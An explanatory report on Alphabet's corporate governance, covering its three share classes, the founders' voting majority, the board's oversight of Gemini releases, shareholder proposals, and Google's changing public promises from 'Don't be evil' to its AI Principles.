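# Alphabet's corporate governance, founder control and shareholder pressure over AI

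## Who decides what at Alphabet

Alphabet Inc. is the American company that owns Google. Its businesses include Google Search, YouTube, the Android operating system, Google Cloud and the driverless taxi service Waymo. Its researchers develop Gemini, the family of AI models that Google builds into its products. Alphabet is listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange, where anyone can buy its shares. It is a parent company, which means it does business through other companies it owns, called subsidiaries.

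Corporate governance is the rules and bodies that divide power over a company among its owners, directors and managers. It matters for AI safety because a dangerous model can also be profitable, in which case someone inside the company needs both the authority and a reason to hold it back.

Alphabet had revenue of $402.8 billion and operating income (profit before tax, interest and investment gains) of $129.0 billion in 2025, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Nearly all of the revenue came from Google. Alphabet's other businesses, which it groups as Other Bets, brought in $1.5 billion.

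Formally, Alphabet's shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and oversees his work. He and the executives under him decide what to build and when to release it.

### Shareholders and the ballot

Alphabet has three classes of shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. This structure lets Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about 53% of the votes while owning about 6% of the shares.

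A controlling shareholder is a person or group with enough votes to decide who sits on the board and which ballot items pass. Page and Brin meet that description as long as they vote the same way, but neither has a majority of the votes alone.

Holders of Class A and Class B shares can vote at the annual meeting or by proxy, which means authorising someone else to cast their votes. Under SEC rules, the company sends them a proxy statement beforehand with the ballot items, the directors' biographies, the pay of top executives and the largest holdings of voting stock. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) went out around April 24, six weeks before the June 5 meeting. It is the fullest public account of how the company governs itself. The board also uses it to campaign for votes, recommending how to vote on every item and arguing against each shareholder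 proposal. If a shareholder returns a signed proxy card without instructions, their shares are voted as the board recommends.

All ten seats on Alphabet's board are up for election every year. A nominee needs a majority of the voting power present at the meeting, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. In 2026 the board nominated its ten sitting directors. Shareholders may nominate rivals if they give advance notice, but Alphabet acknowledges among the risks of owning its stock that several rules in its charter documents make it harder to challenge the board. Shareholders can act only at a meeting, not by written consent. They also cannot cast all their votes for a single candidate, which at other companies helps minority shareholders win a seat. When a director resigns or dies, the remaining directors can choose the replacement.

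### Directors and executives

Page, Brin and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, hold three of the ten board seats. Alphabet classifies the other seven directors as independent under SEC and Nasdaq standards. They include the chair, John Hennessy, a computer scientist and former president of Stanford University. The board appoints and can dismiss the executive officers, plans for their succession, and oversees strategy and risk, but it does not run the company from day to day. In 2025 it met eight times and made one further decision in writing.

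Directors and officers owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. Acting with care includes getting informed before deciding, and loyalty means putting the company's interests before their own. Directors and officers owe no such duty to the public, so a director who wants to hold back a risky model must be able to defend the decision as good for Alphabet. Courts usually defer to directors who decide carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, which makes such a decision easier to defend.

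Alphabet has five executive officers below the board. Four of them hold the same posts at both Alphabet and Google. Pichai is chief executive, Anat Ashkenazi is chief financial officer, Ruth Porat is president and chief investment officer, and Kent Walker is chief legal officer and president of global affairs. The fifth, Philipp Schindler, is chief business officer of Google only.

The same handful of people manage Alphabet and Google, although the two are legally separate. Google LLC is a wholly owned subsidiary, so investors can buy shares of Alphabet but not of Google. In a US Supreme Court filing in a patent case, Google (2026) described itself as a subsidiary of XXVI Holdings Inc., which is in turn a subsidiary of Alphabet. If Alphabet and Google disagreed over a product, Pichai would largely be deciding for both.

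Google DeepMind, the AI research laboratory that develops Gemini, is part of Google. Its head, Demis Hassabis, reports to Pichai and is not one of Alphabet's five executive officers. *Subsidiaries of the Registrant* (2026), an exhibit to Alphabet's annual report, names Google LLC, XXVI Holdings and Alphabet Capital US LLC, but not Google DeepMind. This absence means little, because SEC rules let a company leave out subsidiaries that would be insignificant even when taken together. In its accounts, however, Alphabet reports its central research on frontier models, the most capable AI systems, under "Alphabet-level activities" rather than within Google's own segments.

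Google DeepMind has no outside shareholders with votes of their own. Hassabis has only as much authority over a release as Pichai delegates to him.

### Following a Gemini release up the chain

When Google DeepMind finishes training a new Gemini model, the first people who could keep it out of Google's products are the researchers who test it and the staff who run the company's internal release reviews. Alphabet reports that its Content Adversarial Red Team ran more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which staff attacked the company's models to find weak points. It also reports "governance processes for our AI launches" and oversight of emerging AI issues by senior management. These descriptions come from the board's arguments against three shareholder proposals on AI, so the board had good reason to present the existing controls as sufficient. The board did not say in any of the three replies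 which person or committee must approve a model before release.

If the reviewers and the product teams disagree, the dispute moves up to the executives. Walker oversees the teams responsible for "responsible AI development", along with legal, risk and compliance. Schindler oversees sales at Google and YouTube. Pichai ranks above both and can delay a model without a vote or anyone's permission. He is probably also the most senior person who would routinely decide on releases rather than just hear about them.

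The board could overrule him by instructing him to hold the model back and, if he refused, replacing him. But the directors would first have to know about his decision. Alphabet says AI strategy comes up "regularly and extensively" at full board meetings, and the board's remit covers the risks of "product innovation", so the directors very likely hear about a major new generation of Gemini. However, Alphabet does not describe any board vote on individual models, and with eight meetings a year, the directors could hardly examine each new version.

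The directors also depend on management for most of what they know. Alphabet's description of risk oversight starts from "management reporting processes", including an annual company-wide risk assessment. But the independent directors meet without Pichai at each regular board meeting, and the board and its committees can hire outside advisers at Alphabet's expense without management's consent. If the board suspected a problem with a model, it could commission its own evaluation, though it is not publicly known whether it has ever done so.

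The Risk and Compliance Committee, which the board created in October 2025, can investigate any matter brought to its attention, with full access to records and employees. Its listed responsibilities do not include product approval, and it met once that year. The Executive Committee, which consists of Page, Brin and Pichai, exists to consider "certain high-level business and strategic matters". On paper, this makes it a natural place to decide whether to hold back a model, but it held no meetings in 2025. The three men can also talk informally, and the proxy statement would not record those conversations.

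Ordinary shareholders would normally never see the decision on whether to release a model. The 2026 ballot had fourteen items: the election of directors, the choice of auditor, an enlarged employee stock plan, an advisory vote on executive pay, and ten shareholder proposals. The board responded to three of the proposals by describing its AI controls. Those three asked for formal committee oversight of AI, an outside assessment of AI-generated misinformation, and a report on the data used to train models. None asked Alphabet to delay or withdraw a model. A shareholder who objected to a release in July could vote against the directors the following June, after the model had been in use for eleven months, but would still need the founders' votes to win.

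Page and Brin have more influence than other shareholders because they sit on the board, hear what the other directors hear, and can together decide who else is a director. Pichai would have to take an objection from both of them seriously long before it came to a shareholder vote.

Governments are outside this chain but can constrain everyone in it. Alphabet notes that California and New York passed laws in 2025 imposing safety and reporting obligations on developers of frontier models. These obligations give executives a reason to delay a model regardless of the founders' views or next quarter's revenue.

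### Three questions for any safety mechanism

Many arrangements at Alphabet look as if they could put safety ahead of revenue. To judge whether one actually could, it helps to ask who can invoke it, whom it binds, and whether it has ever delayed or stopped a product.

The formal rules often overstate how many people can start a governance process at Alphabet. A majority of the ten directors can dismiss Pichai, the chief executive, but the directors need votes to keep their seats, and Page and Brin have most of the votes. A campaign to remove him over AI safety would probably fail if the founders opposed it and might be unnecessary if they supported it. A small investor can start a shareholder proposal without asking the founders, but they can then vote it down.

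The board's instructions bind Pichai. Shareholders' vote on executive pay is advisory, and a shareholder proposal is usually a request that the directors may decline even if it passes. An internal policy binds the employees who work under it, but the executives who adopted it can generally rewrite it.

Of the three questions, whether a mechanism has ever delayed or stopped a product is the hardest to answer from outside. One withdrawal became public in October 2025, when Google removed its Gemma model from AI Studio, a platform for developers, after a US senator alleged that the model had fabricated "serious criminal allegations" about her. Google acted only after release, on one platform, and under pressure from a politician. Vancity Investment Management recounted the episode in the misinformation proposal that Alphabet printed in its proxy statement, but did not mention any role for the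 board or shareholders. Executives can also postpone launches without the public knowing. The lack of public examples therefore cannot prove that a mechanism has never worked, but it gives outsiders little reason to rely on one.

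## How three share classes give two founders a majority of votes

Alphabet's three classes of shares differ only in their votes. Every share brings the same dividend and the same claim on assets if the company closes, according to Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter. Class A and Class C shares trade on Nasdaq as GOOGL and GOOG. Class B shares have no public market, and Alphabet's directors and executive officers hold 92% of them.

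A holder's voting power is their own votes divided by all votes:

voting power = (10 × Class B held + Class A held) ÷ (10 × all Class B + all Class A)

Class C does not appear in the formula, so an investor could buy a billion Class C shares without gaining a vote. The table applies the formula to the shares that existed on April 6, 2026, the date that determined who could vote at that year's annual meeting. The Class A and Class B counts come from Alphabet, and the Class C count comes from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings and vote results.

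| Class | Votes per share | Shares (millions) | Part of all shares | Votes (millions) | Part of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5,823.7 | 48.1% | 5,823.7 | 41.1% |
| B | 10 | 835.8 | 6.9% | 8,357.8 | 58.9% |
| C | 0 | 5,456.3 | 45.0% | 0 | 0% |
| Total | | 12,115.8 | 100% | 14,181.5 | 100% |

Larry Page's 389.1 million Class B shares gave him 3.891 billion votes, or 27.4% of the total. Sergey Brin's 358.9 million Class B shares and about 37,000 Class A shares gave him 25.3%. Together they had 52.7% of the votes.

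In its most recent disclosure, from 2024, the asset manager BlackRock reported 356.9 million Class A shares, almost exactly as many as Brin has in Class B. Each Class B share carries ten votes to Class A's one, so BlackRock has 2.5% of the votes, about a tenth of Brin's voting power.

The founders' Class A and Class B shares make up 6.2% of all Alphabet shares. This understates their financial stake, because the ownership table in the proxy statement leaves out Class C. In 2014, Google gave every shareholder one Class C share for each share they owned, so the founders probably have a large Class C holding too. If they still own about as many Class C shares as Class B, their stake is closer to 12%, which is still less than a quarter of their share of the votes.

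### What would end the majority

In April 2026, Page and Brin had 389 million more votes than half the total. They could lose that margin by selling shares, or Alphabet could reduce it by issuing new ones.

A holder can convert a Class B share into a Class A share at any time. When a founder converts a share and sells it, the founders lose ten votes. The total falls by only nine, because the buyer gets one vote. If the founders convert and sell *x* million shares, they reach exactly half of the votes when:

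7,480 − 10*x* = ½ × (14,181.5 − 9*x*)

The founders would lose their majority of votes if they converted about 71 million Class B shares, less than a tenth of their Class B holding, into Class A shares and sold them. If they kept the Class A shares, they would have to convert about 86 million to lose it.

New Class A shares dilute the founders' voting power much more slowly, because each adds only one vote. To reduce the founders to half of the votes, Alphabet would have to issue about 778 million Class A shares, equal to 13% of the number that existed in April. Those shares would be worth about $276 billion at the price investors paid in a June 2026 share sale.

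The founders' percentage of the vote rises when other Class B holders convert their shares to Class A. About 88 million Class B shares belong to people other than Page and Brin, including the director John Doerr. If all of those shares were converted, the total number of votes would shrink and the founders would have 55.9%. Alphabet's buybacks of Class A shares also raise the founders' percentage slightly, because each retired share removes a vote that belonged to someone else.

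Holders of Class B shares do convert them, so *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* goes too far in calling the gap between ownership and control "stable by construction" on the grounds that Class B never reaches the market. The number of Class B shares fell from 864 million in October 2024, as reported in Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2024), to 835 million in July 2026. The totals don't show who converted, but even if the founders had converted all 29 million, they would need more than four years at that pace to convert 71 million.

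Page and Brin would not immediately lose control if they fell below half of the total voting power, because many shareholders do not vote. To pass, a ballot item needs a majority of the voting power present at the meeting. In June 2026, the founders' shares made up about 60% of the votes that counted on most items. If turnout among other shareholders stayed the same, the founders would have to convert and sell roughly 240 million shares, about a third of their Class B, before everyone else together could outvote them.

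The sale of one founder's entire stake would have a larger effect. If Page alone converted and sold all his shares, Brin would have about 34% of the votes, and if only Brin did, Page would have about 36%. The remaining founder would still be by far the largest voter, but he would need other shareholders' support to win a vote.

### What ties the founders together

There is no public evidence that Page and Brin have agreed to vote the same way. Alphabet states that, apart from exceptions in its footnotes, it believes each person in its ownership table has "sole voting and investment power" over their shares. The footnotes list no voting agreement between the two. Under SEC rules, shareholders who agree to vote together count as a group, and each member counts as an owner of all the group's shares. Alphabet lists each founder as owning only his own. This makes a formal agreement unlikely, though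 Alphabet relies partly on what shareholders tell it. The founders have also worked together since the 1990s and could coordinate their votes without a formal agreement.

Without a contract, Page and Brin are also free to disagree. If they did, the other shareholders would decide the result. At the June 2026 turnout, Page would need about 47% of the remaining votes to win against Brin, and Brin would need about 53% to win against Page. A safety measure that one founder supported and the other opposed would therefore depend on index funds and other large investors, whose votes normally don't affect the outcome.

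The founders cannot simply sell their control to someone else, because a Class B share turns into a Class A share when its holder sells it or gives it away. A buyer of all of Page's shares would receive 389 million votes instead of 3.9 billion. Google set out these transfer rules in its 2004 prospectus for investors, and Alphabet inherited them when it replaced Google as the listed company in 2015.

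The conversion rule has exceptions for estate planning and for transfers between the founders. A holder can move Class B shares into a trust and keep the ten votes per share if he still controls them. Brin, for example, has 345,400 Class B shares in two charitable trusts of which he is the only trustee. Page and Brin could also transfer their shares to each other without triggering conversion.

Class B shares normally convert to Class A when their holder dies. A founder can arrange for the other to take over his votes, but under the 2004 terms those shares still convert nine months after his death. The survivor could then hold a majority alone for nine months and about a third of the votes afterwards. Founder control has no fixed end date, but it probably could not last long after either man dies. Page was 53 and Brin 52 in April 2026.

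### Why Google created shares without votes

When Google listed in August 2004, it had only two classes of shares. Investors bought Class A shares, and the founders and other existing holders kept Class B. Page and Brin told investors in a letter that they wanted a structure "designed for stability over long time horizons".

Two share classes gave the founders control but could not preserve it indefinitely. Whenever Google issued Class A shares to pay employees or buy other companies, it created votes that the founders did not hold. The founders also gave up votes whenever they sold stock. In April 2012, Page and Brin told shareholders that this gradual dilution would undermine the structure, and the company proposed a third class with no votes.

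Shareholders approved the plan that June, and the founders voted on it although it protected their own position. The investors behind a 2026 proposal for equal voting argue that the plan passed mainly because of the insiders' ten-vote shares, even though other shareholders opposed it.

Google distributed the new shares in April 2014, one Class C share for every Class A or Class B share. Each investor then had the same number of votes and twice as many shares, each worth about half as much. But Google could now issue stock without creating more votes, and its founders could sell their Class C shares without losing any votes.

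Some shareholders had already brought a class action on behalf of Class A holders in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about companies incorporated in that state. They argued that Page and Brin were getting lasting control at other shareholders' expense without paying for it, and that the directors had breached their fiduciary duty by agreeing.

The two sides settled in June 2013, shortly before the trial. Google kept its plan but promised compensation if Class C shares traded at least 1% below Class A on average during their first year. The compensation rose with the gap, reaching its maximum at 5%. The gap was large enough that Google paid about $522 million in 2015, mostly in additional Class C shares.

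The founders had agreed to give up a Class B share for each Class C share they sold, so that they could not cash out while keeping all their votes. The settlement also made it harder for the board to release them from this promise. Alphabet signed new versions of the agreements with each founder in October 2015. The agreements restrict what Page and Brin can sell but do not require them to vote together.

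The lawsuit therefore got shareholders money and some protection, but no votes. The case never went to trial, so no court decided whether the directors had acted properly in creating Class C.

Investors pay little extra for an Alphabet vote. In June 2026, the company sold Class A shares at $355.20 and Class C shares at $351.80, a difference of just under 1%. The difference is small possibly because a vote is worth little to an investor who cannot change the result, though other factors, such as how easily each class trades, can also affect it.

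### Paying staff in Class C

Alphabet pays much of its employees' compensation in Google Stock Units (GSUs). Each GSU gives an employee one non-voting Class C share after they have stayed in the job for a set time. These awards dilute every shareholder's ownership, including the founders', but do not reduce the founders' voting power.

At the 2026 meeting, shareholders added 200 million Class C shares to the employee stock plan. The plan then covered 1,016 million shares, counting both awards Alphabet had already promised and shares set aside for future ones, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*. If Alphabet issued all of these as Class A shares instead, that alone would reduce the founders' voting power from 52.7% to 49.2%, ending their majority.

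It would take years for employees to receive that many shares, and Alphabet could buy back some of its stock in the meantime. But because it pays employees in non-voting shares, it doesn't have to keep buying back stock to protect the founders' position.

Google researchers who are worried about the company's AI work may own a lot of Alphabet's Class C stock and still have no vote on a shareholder proposal about the models they build. To get a vote, they would have to sell Class C shares and buy Class A shares.

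### The share sale of June 2026

In June 2026, Alphabet began selling new shares under an $80 billion plan to expand its AI infrastructure (Alphabet, 2026). It sold no Class B shares. Investors bought 29 million Class A shares and 29 million Class C shares in a public offering, and an affiliate of Berkshire Hathaway bought another 14 million of each.

The 43 million new Class A shares were the only ones in these two sales that carried votes. By July 15, Alphabet had 5,868 million Class A, 835 million Class B and 5,527 million Class C shares. If Page and Brin still had the same holdings as in April, their voting power was 52.6%. The sales raised about $30 billion for Alphabet and reduced the founders' voting power by roughly a tenth of a percentage point.

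The company also sold preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders receive theirs and has almost no voting rights. Half of it will convert into Class A shares and half into non-voting Class C shares, mostly around May 2029. The half that converts into Class C is called "Series B" preferred stock, but it is unrelated to the founders' Class B shares. The other series will become about 22 million to 27 million Class A shares.

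The last part of the plan lets Alphabet sell up to $40 billion of Class A and Class C shares on the open market over time. Alphabet raised $12.4 billion this way in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026), which does not break down the sales by class. Even if Alphabet sold the full $40 billion as Class A shares at June's offering price, and the preferred stock converted into the largest possible number of shares, Page and Brin would still have about 52.1% of the votes.

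Alphabet's three share classes let it raise very large sums for AI without its founders giving up control. New investors get a financial stake in its AI spending but almost no formal say in how the company uses the money.

### The case for one vote per share

A group of investors has tried to end this arrangement through the annual shareholder vote. In 2026, Mercy Investment Services and the pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management asked the board to take "all practicable steps" towards giving every share one vote. They suggested phasing out the unequal voting rights within seven years, or over another period the board could justify.

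Their main argument is that Alphabet takes the public's money without giving the public an equal say. They add that Page and Brin kept control after they stopped running the company day to day, and that employees who receive Class C shares cannot use them to hold executives to account. They cite the Council of Institutional Investors, an American association of pension funds and other large investors, in support of the seven-year limit. If Google had adopted such a limit when it listed, the founders' extra votes would have expired in 2011, before the company proposed Class C.

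Alphabet's board replied that the share structure protects the company from short-term pressure and lets management take calculated risks on large projects, including AI. It credited much of the company's success to the founders' leadership. It also argued that independent directors, annual elections and the new Risk and Compliance Committee already hold management accountable.

The last of these arguments is weak, because even a director who is independent of management needs Page and Brin's support to be elected. The argument about short-term pressure is better, because founders with a majority of the votes can accept a lower share price for several years without fearing that investors will replace them. That could help them delay a profitable but dangerous model, but it would protect them equally well if they wanted to release one against the wishes of most other investors.

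Alphabet may have succeeded commercially because of founder control, or because it had an exceptionally good business that would have grown under ordinary voting rules. Its success alone does not show which. Researchers have tried to separate these effects by comparing many companies.

*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) studied American companies with two classes of stock and found that they tended to be worth more when insiders owned a larger financial stake, and less when insiders had more votes. This fits the worry that people with much more control than ownership lose too little money when they make mistakes. Still, companies do not choose their share classes at random, so the pattern does not prove that unequal votes lower a company's value.

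The company's age also seems to matter. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found that companies with unequal votes tended to list at higher valuations than comparable companies, but that this advantage faded over the following years. In his 2018 speech *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, reported that seven or more years after listing, companies with permanent dual-class structures traded at a significant discount to those whose structures had an expiry date.

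These findings support a time limit on unequal voting rights more than an outright ban. Founders may know best what a young company needs, but lose that advantage as it grows and they step back. However, the studies measure a company's value to its shareholders and don't assess whether it makes careful decisions about dangerous technology. With equal voting, Alphabet would answer mostly to large asset managers, and nothing in this research suggests that they would accept lower profits for AI safety.

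Even if the proposal had passed, it could not have changed the share classes by itself, because it was a request to the board. Delaware law requires the holders of a class to approve any change to the company's charter that would reduce their rights, and Page and Brin own 89% of Class B. Alphabet's charter also requires all directors to agree before shareholders can vote on such a change. Both founders are directors, so either could block it alone.

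The founders could also achieve much of what NorthStar wants without a charter amendment by converting their Class B shares into Class A. Their combined voting power would then fall to about 10%, though Class C holders would still have no votes.

### How outside shareholders voted

The equal-voting proposal received 31.10% support on June 5, 2026, more than any other shareholder proposal on the ballot. Support was similar in earlier years, at 30.63% in 2025 and 30.7% in 2023, the latter calculated from the counts in Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023).

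These percentages mostly reflect the founders' opposition. Alphabet does not publish separate results for each class, so analysts estimate the outside vote, which is the result without Class B. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* does this using the vote counts that Alphabet filed with the SEC on June 11 in a Form 8-K, a notice of important company events. It assumes that holders voted every Class B share as the board recommended.

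About 3,847 million votes supported the proposal, 8,503 million opposed it and 20 million abstained. The board had recommended voting against, so the calculation removes all 8,358 million Class B votes from the opposition. That leaves about 145 million votes against:

3,847 ÷ (3,847 + 145 + 20) = 95.9%

For an item the board supports, the method instead subtracts the Class B votes from the "for" votes. In both cases, it leaves out shares that brokers could not vote on the item because the owners had given no instructions.

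For a shareholder proposal, this method gives the highest outside support that the published counts allow, although the analysis calls it "conservative". If some Class B holders did not vote, the calculation removes votes that were never cast and attributes some Class A opposition to Class B, so outside support would be lower than 95.9%. It would also be lower if some Class B holders voted for the proposal, because the calculation counts their votes as outside support.

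Page and Brin seem very likely to have voted all their shares against the proposal, which would limit the possible error. The other Class B holders had 878 million votes. In that case, support among Class A holders was about 79% if none of those other holders voted, and still about 74% if they all voted for equal voting, which is hard to imagine. So most outside votes favoured the change under any plausible assumption, though "96%" is more precise than the evidence allows.

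Because of the same uncertainty, small changes between years are not good evidence that investors changed their minds. NorthStar calculated that 98% of outside votes supported the proposal in 2025. The estimate for 2026 is about two points lower, while the official result rose by half a point.

The estimate also covers only the shareholders who voted. The 3,847 million votes in favour equal about 66% of all Class A shares, including those not voted. Class A shares are the only voting shares the public can buy. On the official count, the proposal would have passed with about 60% if Brin had voted for it, or about 63% if Page had.

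## Public promises, from "Don't be evil" to the AI Principles

Because outside shareholders cannot outvote Page and Brin when the two agree, they depend partly on promises from the founders and the company. The best-known promises date from 2004, when Google went public. Google later wrote codes of conduct for its staff and, in 2018, principles for its work on AI.

### The 2004 letter to investors

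Page and Brin addressed investors directly in Google's *Founders' IPO Letter* (2004), part of the registration statement that Google had to file with the SEC before selling shares. They took much of the idea from Warren Buffett's essays for shareholders of his company, Berkshire Hathaway.

Their first promise was to accept worse short-term results whenever this served shareholders better in the long term. The period they had in mind was fairly modest, since they expected most projects to show some benefit within a year or two and planned around scenarios three to five years ahead.

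The founders also declined to give traditional earnings guidance, a company's public forecasts of its own profits. Managers who have announced a profit target may cut corners to reach it, and the founders compared them to a dieter "stepping on a scale every half hour". A company that gives no guidance can delay an AI model and lose revenue without missing its own forecast. Analysts still publish forecasts, so some pressure remains.

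Under the heading "Don't be evil", Page and Brin wrote that Google should do good things for the world "even if we forgo some short term gains". They expected this to leave shareholders better off in the long run. The only concrete commitments they tied to the motto were to keep users' trust and to refuse payment for search results.

The founders wrote that Google had "a responsibility to the world" and that the dual-class structure, which protected their control, "helps ensure that this responsibility is met". At the time of the listing, they expected to hold 37.6% of the votes together with Eric Schmidt, then the chief executive, while all executives and directors combined would hold 61.4%. Page and Brin predicted that their influence would grow as other people's shares changed hands, and by April 2026 the two of them held a majority of the votes.

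This guarantee depends entirely on the founders who gave it, because they did not define evil, name anyone to rule on complaints, or accept any penalty for breaking their word. They warned investors that the benefits of the structure might never arrive and acknowledged a duty to advance shareholders' interests.

In the same letter, Page and Brin promised to pursue high-risk projects, such as one with a 10% chance of earning a billion dollars, and to release improvements immediately even if a delay would make the financial results look smoother. They were discussing the risk that shareholders would lose money, not the risk that a product would harm the public. Thinking long term also doesn't require being careful, so an executive could quote the letter as easily to justify launching a powerful model early as to justify holding it back.

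### What Google removed from its code of conduct

"Don't be evil" predates the letter. Quartz dates it to 2001, when employees were trying to describe the company's values without sounding corporate. Two early employees, Paul Buchheit and Amit Patel, usually get the credit, according to WHYY's *Ex-Google workers sue company, saying it betrayed ‘Don’t Be Evil’ motto* (2021). Google's *2005 Founders' Letter* called the motto the company's "moral compass", and an early version of Google's code of conduct opened with it.

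Alphabet adopted its own *Code of Conduct* on October 2, 2015. The code left out the motto "Don't be evil" and told employees to "do the right thing", which it explained as following the law, acting honourably and treating each other with respect. The rest dealt with conflicts of interest, honest accounts and legal compliance.

Google kept "Don't be evil" in its own code of conduct, as The Next Web pointed out at the time. This mattered more than the wording of Alphabet's code, because Alphabet tells its subsidiaries' employees to follow their own employer's rules. Researchers at Google DeepMind, which is part of Google, therefore come under Google's code.

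Google removed most mentions of "Don't be evil" from its code of conduct in spring 2018. Quartz compared copies archived on April 21 and May 4. The older copy began with the motto and explained it as giving users unbiased access to information, obeying the law, acting honourably and treating colleagues well. It also described the whole code as a way of putting "Don't be evil" into practice. In the newer copy, Google had removed the explanation and described the code as a way of putting "Google's values" into practice. The motto remained only in the last line, where Google asked employees to remember it and speak up if something seemed wrong. Google declined to comment on the change.

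The motto was still in Google's code of conduct after the 2018 edit, and it was also in a version from September 2020. The version last updated in January 2024, which was still on Alphabet's website in July 2026, ends with it. Many people have nevertheless believed since the edit that Google deleted the motto altogether. Fortune (2025) called it "dead and buried", and WHYY assumed that Google had removed it in 2018 and later restored it.

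Google removed the definition of "Don't be evil" from its code of conduct but kept the slogan. Employees lost little practical protection, because the old preface did not tell them which products or customers to refuse. But the edit shows how easily the company can change such a promise. Google rewrote the preface without explaining why, and the public found out by comparing archived web pages.

### How staff ended a Pentagon contract

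In the same spring, Google employees forced a more important change. Google had developed AI that helped the US military analyse drone footage for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. Thousands of employees signed a petition in April asking Pichai to cancel the partnership, and dozens resigned the following month, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). Digital Trends put the number of signatures at more than 4,000.

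Around the start of June, Google said it would not renew the contract. On June 7, Pichai published the company's first AI Principles. The order of events strongly suggests that the protest caused both decisions, and reporters at the time described Google as acting under pressure.

Alphabet's governance gave the employees no formal right to approve or reject the contract, but they could embarrass the company in public and resign. Google needs skilled engineers, and its rivals want to hire the same people, so executives probably took the resignations more seriously than they would have taken a shareholder proposal with similar support.

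Project Maven is a rare public case in which people without votes or executive authority changed a business decision at Google on ethical grounds. Any employee could join the protest without the founders' approval. The contract ended even though the petition was not binding.

The protest also had limits. The petition had asked Google to cancel the contract, but Google let it run out instead. Pichai said that Google would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). Employees can also only object to what they know about. Thousands of them saw military drones as an obvious moral problem, but they might not unite as readily against a new AI model whose danger was subtle and disputed, especially if they had spent a year building it.

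### The AI Principles of 2018

Pichai set out seven objectives for Google's AI, among them to be socially beneficial, to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, and to be accountable to people. He called them "concrete standards" that would govern research and affect business decisions, as Becker's Hospital Review's *The 4 types of AI Google says it won’t develop* (2018) reported. The principles also had a list of four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy:

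- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly help to injure them;
- surveillance technologies that violate internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

This list was much more specific than "Don't be evil", so an outsider who learned of a contract could compare it with the four categories and accuse Google of breaking its promise.

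The wording of the AI Principles left Google a lot of discretion. A technology can do serious damage without causing "overall" harm if its benefits are large enough. The weapons clause depended on a technology's principal purpose, and software that sorts drone footage can help soldiers choose targets without having injury as its main purpose. Google could have argued that the clause allowed Project Maven.

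Google also listed four factors for judging technologies with several uses: how close the technology was to a harmful use, whether it was unique or widely available, how large its effects would be, and whether Google was supplying a general tool or building a custom one. Ordinary cloud storage for an army would look acceptable on most of these factors, but a custom targeting system would not. Many real contracts fall between the two, and Google decided those cases itself.

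The larger gap for AI safety was that three of the four exclusions concerned what customers do with AI and had little bearing on whether a general-purpose model was too dangerous to release. The clause on overall harm could have covered such a model, but it did not specify how to measure harm or who should do so. Google DeepMind later addressed dangerous capabilities in a separate policy, the Frontier Safety Framework.

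### The revision of February 2025

On February 4, 2025, Google removed the whole list of "AI applications we will not pursue" from its AI Principles. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) confirmed the change in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* by checking the page against earlier screenshots.

The new version has three principles, which Google (2025) summarises as bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. Under the second, Google promises to use "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (Jersey Evening Post, 2025) to keep its AI in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

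International law and human rights appear in both versions, but in 2018 Google promised to refuse certain projects, whereas since 2025 it has promised to manage its projects with suitable care. A breach is now much harder to show from outside the company, because a critic has to show that Google's oversight of a weapon was not "appropriate", rather than only that Google was building one.

Google announced the revision in a blog post, *Responsible AI* (2025), by James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. The title did not indicate a change in policy. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the post appeared shortly before Alphabet's annual results. Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about the missing promises, a spokesperson pointed to the post, which did not mention them.

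The names on the post do not show who made the decision. Pichai had introduced the original principles and could have stopped the revision, so he very likely agreed to it. Shareholders had no say, because the AI Principles are a company policy that management can rewrite without a vote.

Manyika and Hassabis gave a geopolitical reason for the new principles. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead, guided by values such as freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They also argued that companies and governments that share these values should work together. A year later, Google (2026) explained more generally that the update reflected its latest understanding of the opportunities and risks of AI.

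The first argument has some force. If authoritarian governments are building AI weapons, a democratic country is worse off when its most capable companies refuse to help defend it. A blanket refusal may also leave the work to companies that take less care.

But this argument does not explain why Google dropped the surveillance clause, or why two senior executives wrote about the new principles without mentioning what Google had removed. The clause excluded only surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, which a government committed to human rights should rarely need. In a letter to Google, Senator Markey's office called the replacement language vague and noted that the post barely touched on the change. Some Alphabet investors have also objected to the loss of categorical limits.

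The appeal to competition is the most worrying part for AI safety, because it could justify dropping almost any commitment that puts Google at a disadvantage. Rivals will nearly always be close behind, and a promise to delay a dangerous model would disadvantage Google far more than its promise not to build weapons. If competition was a good enough reason to withdraw the weapons promise, executives could use it again to withdraw a promise to delay a dangerous model.

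Google has continued to work with the US military under the new principles. In April 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief confirmed that the Department of Defense would expand its use of Gemini, according to Reuters. Google has no published rule about where its military work stops. The expansion does not show that Google is doing something it would have refused in 2018, however, because the old principles also allowed military work outside weapons and harmful surveillance.

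### Who could enforce a promise

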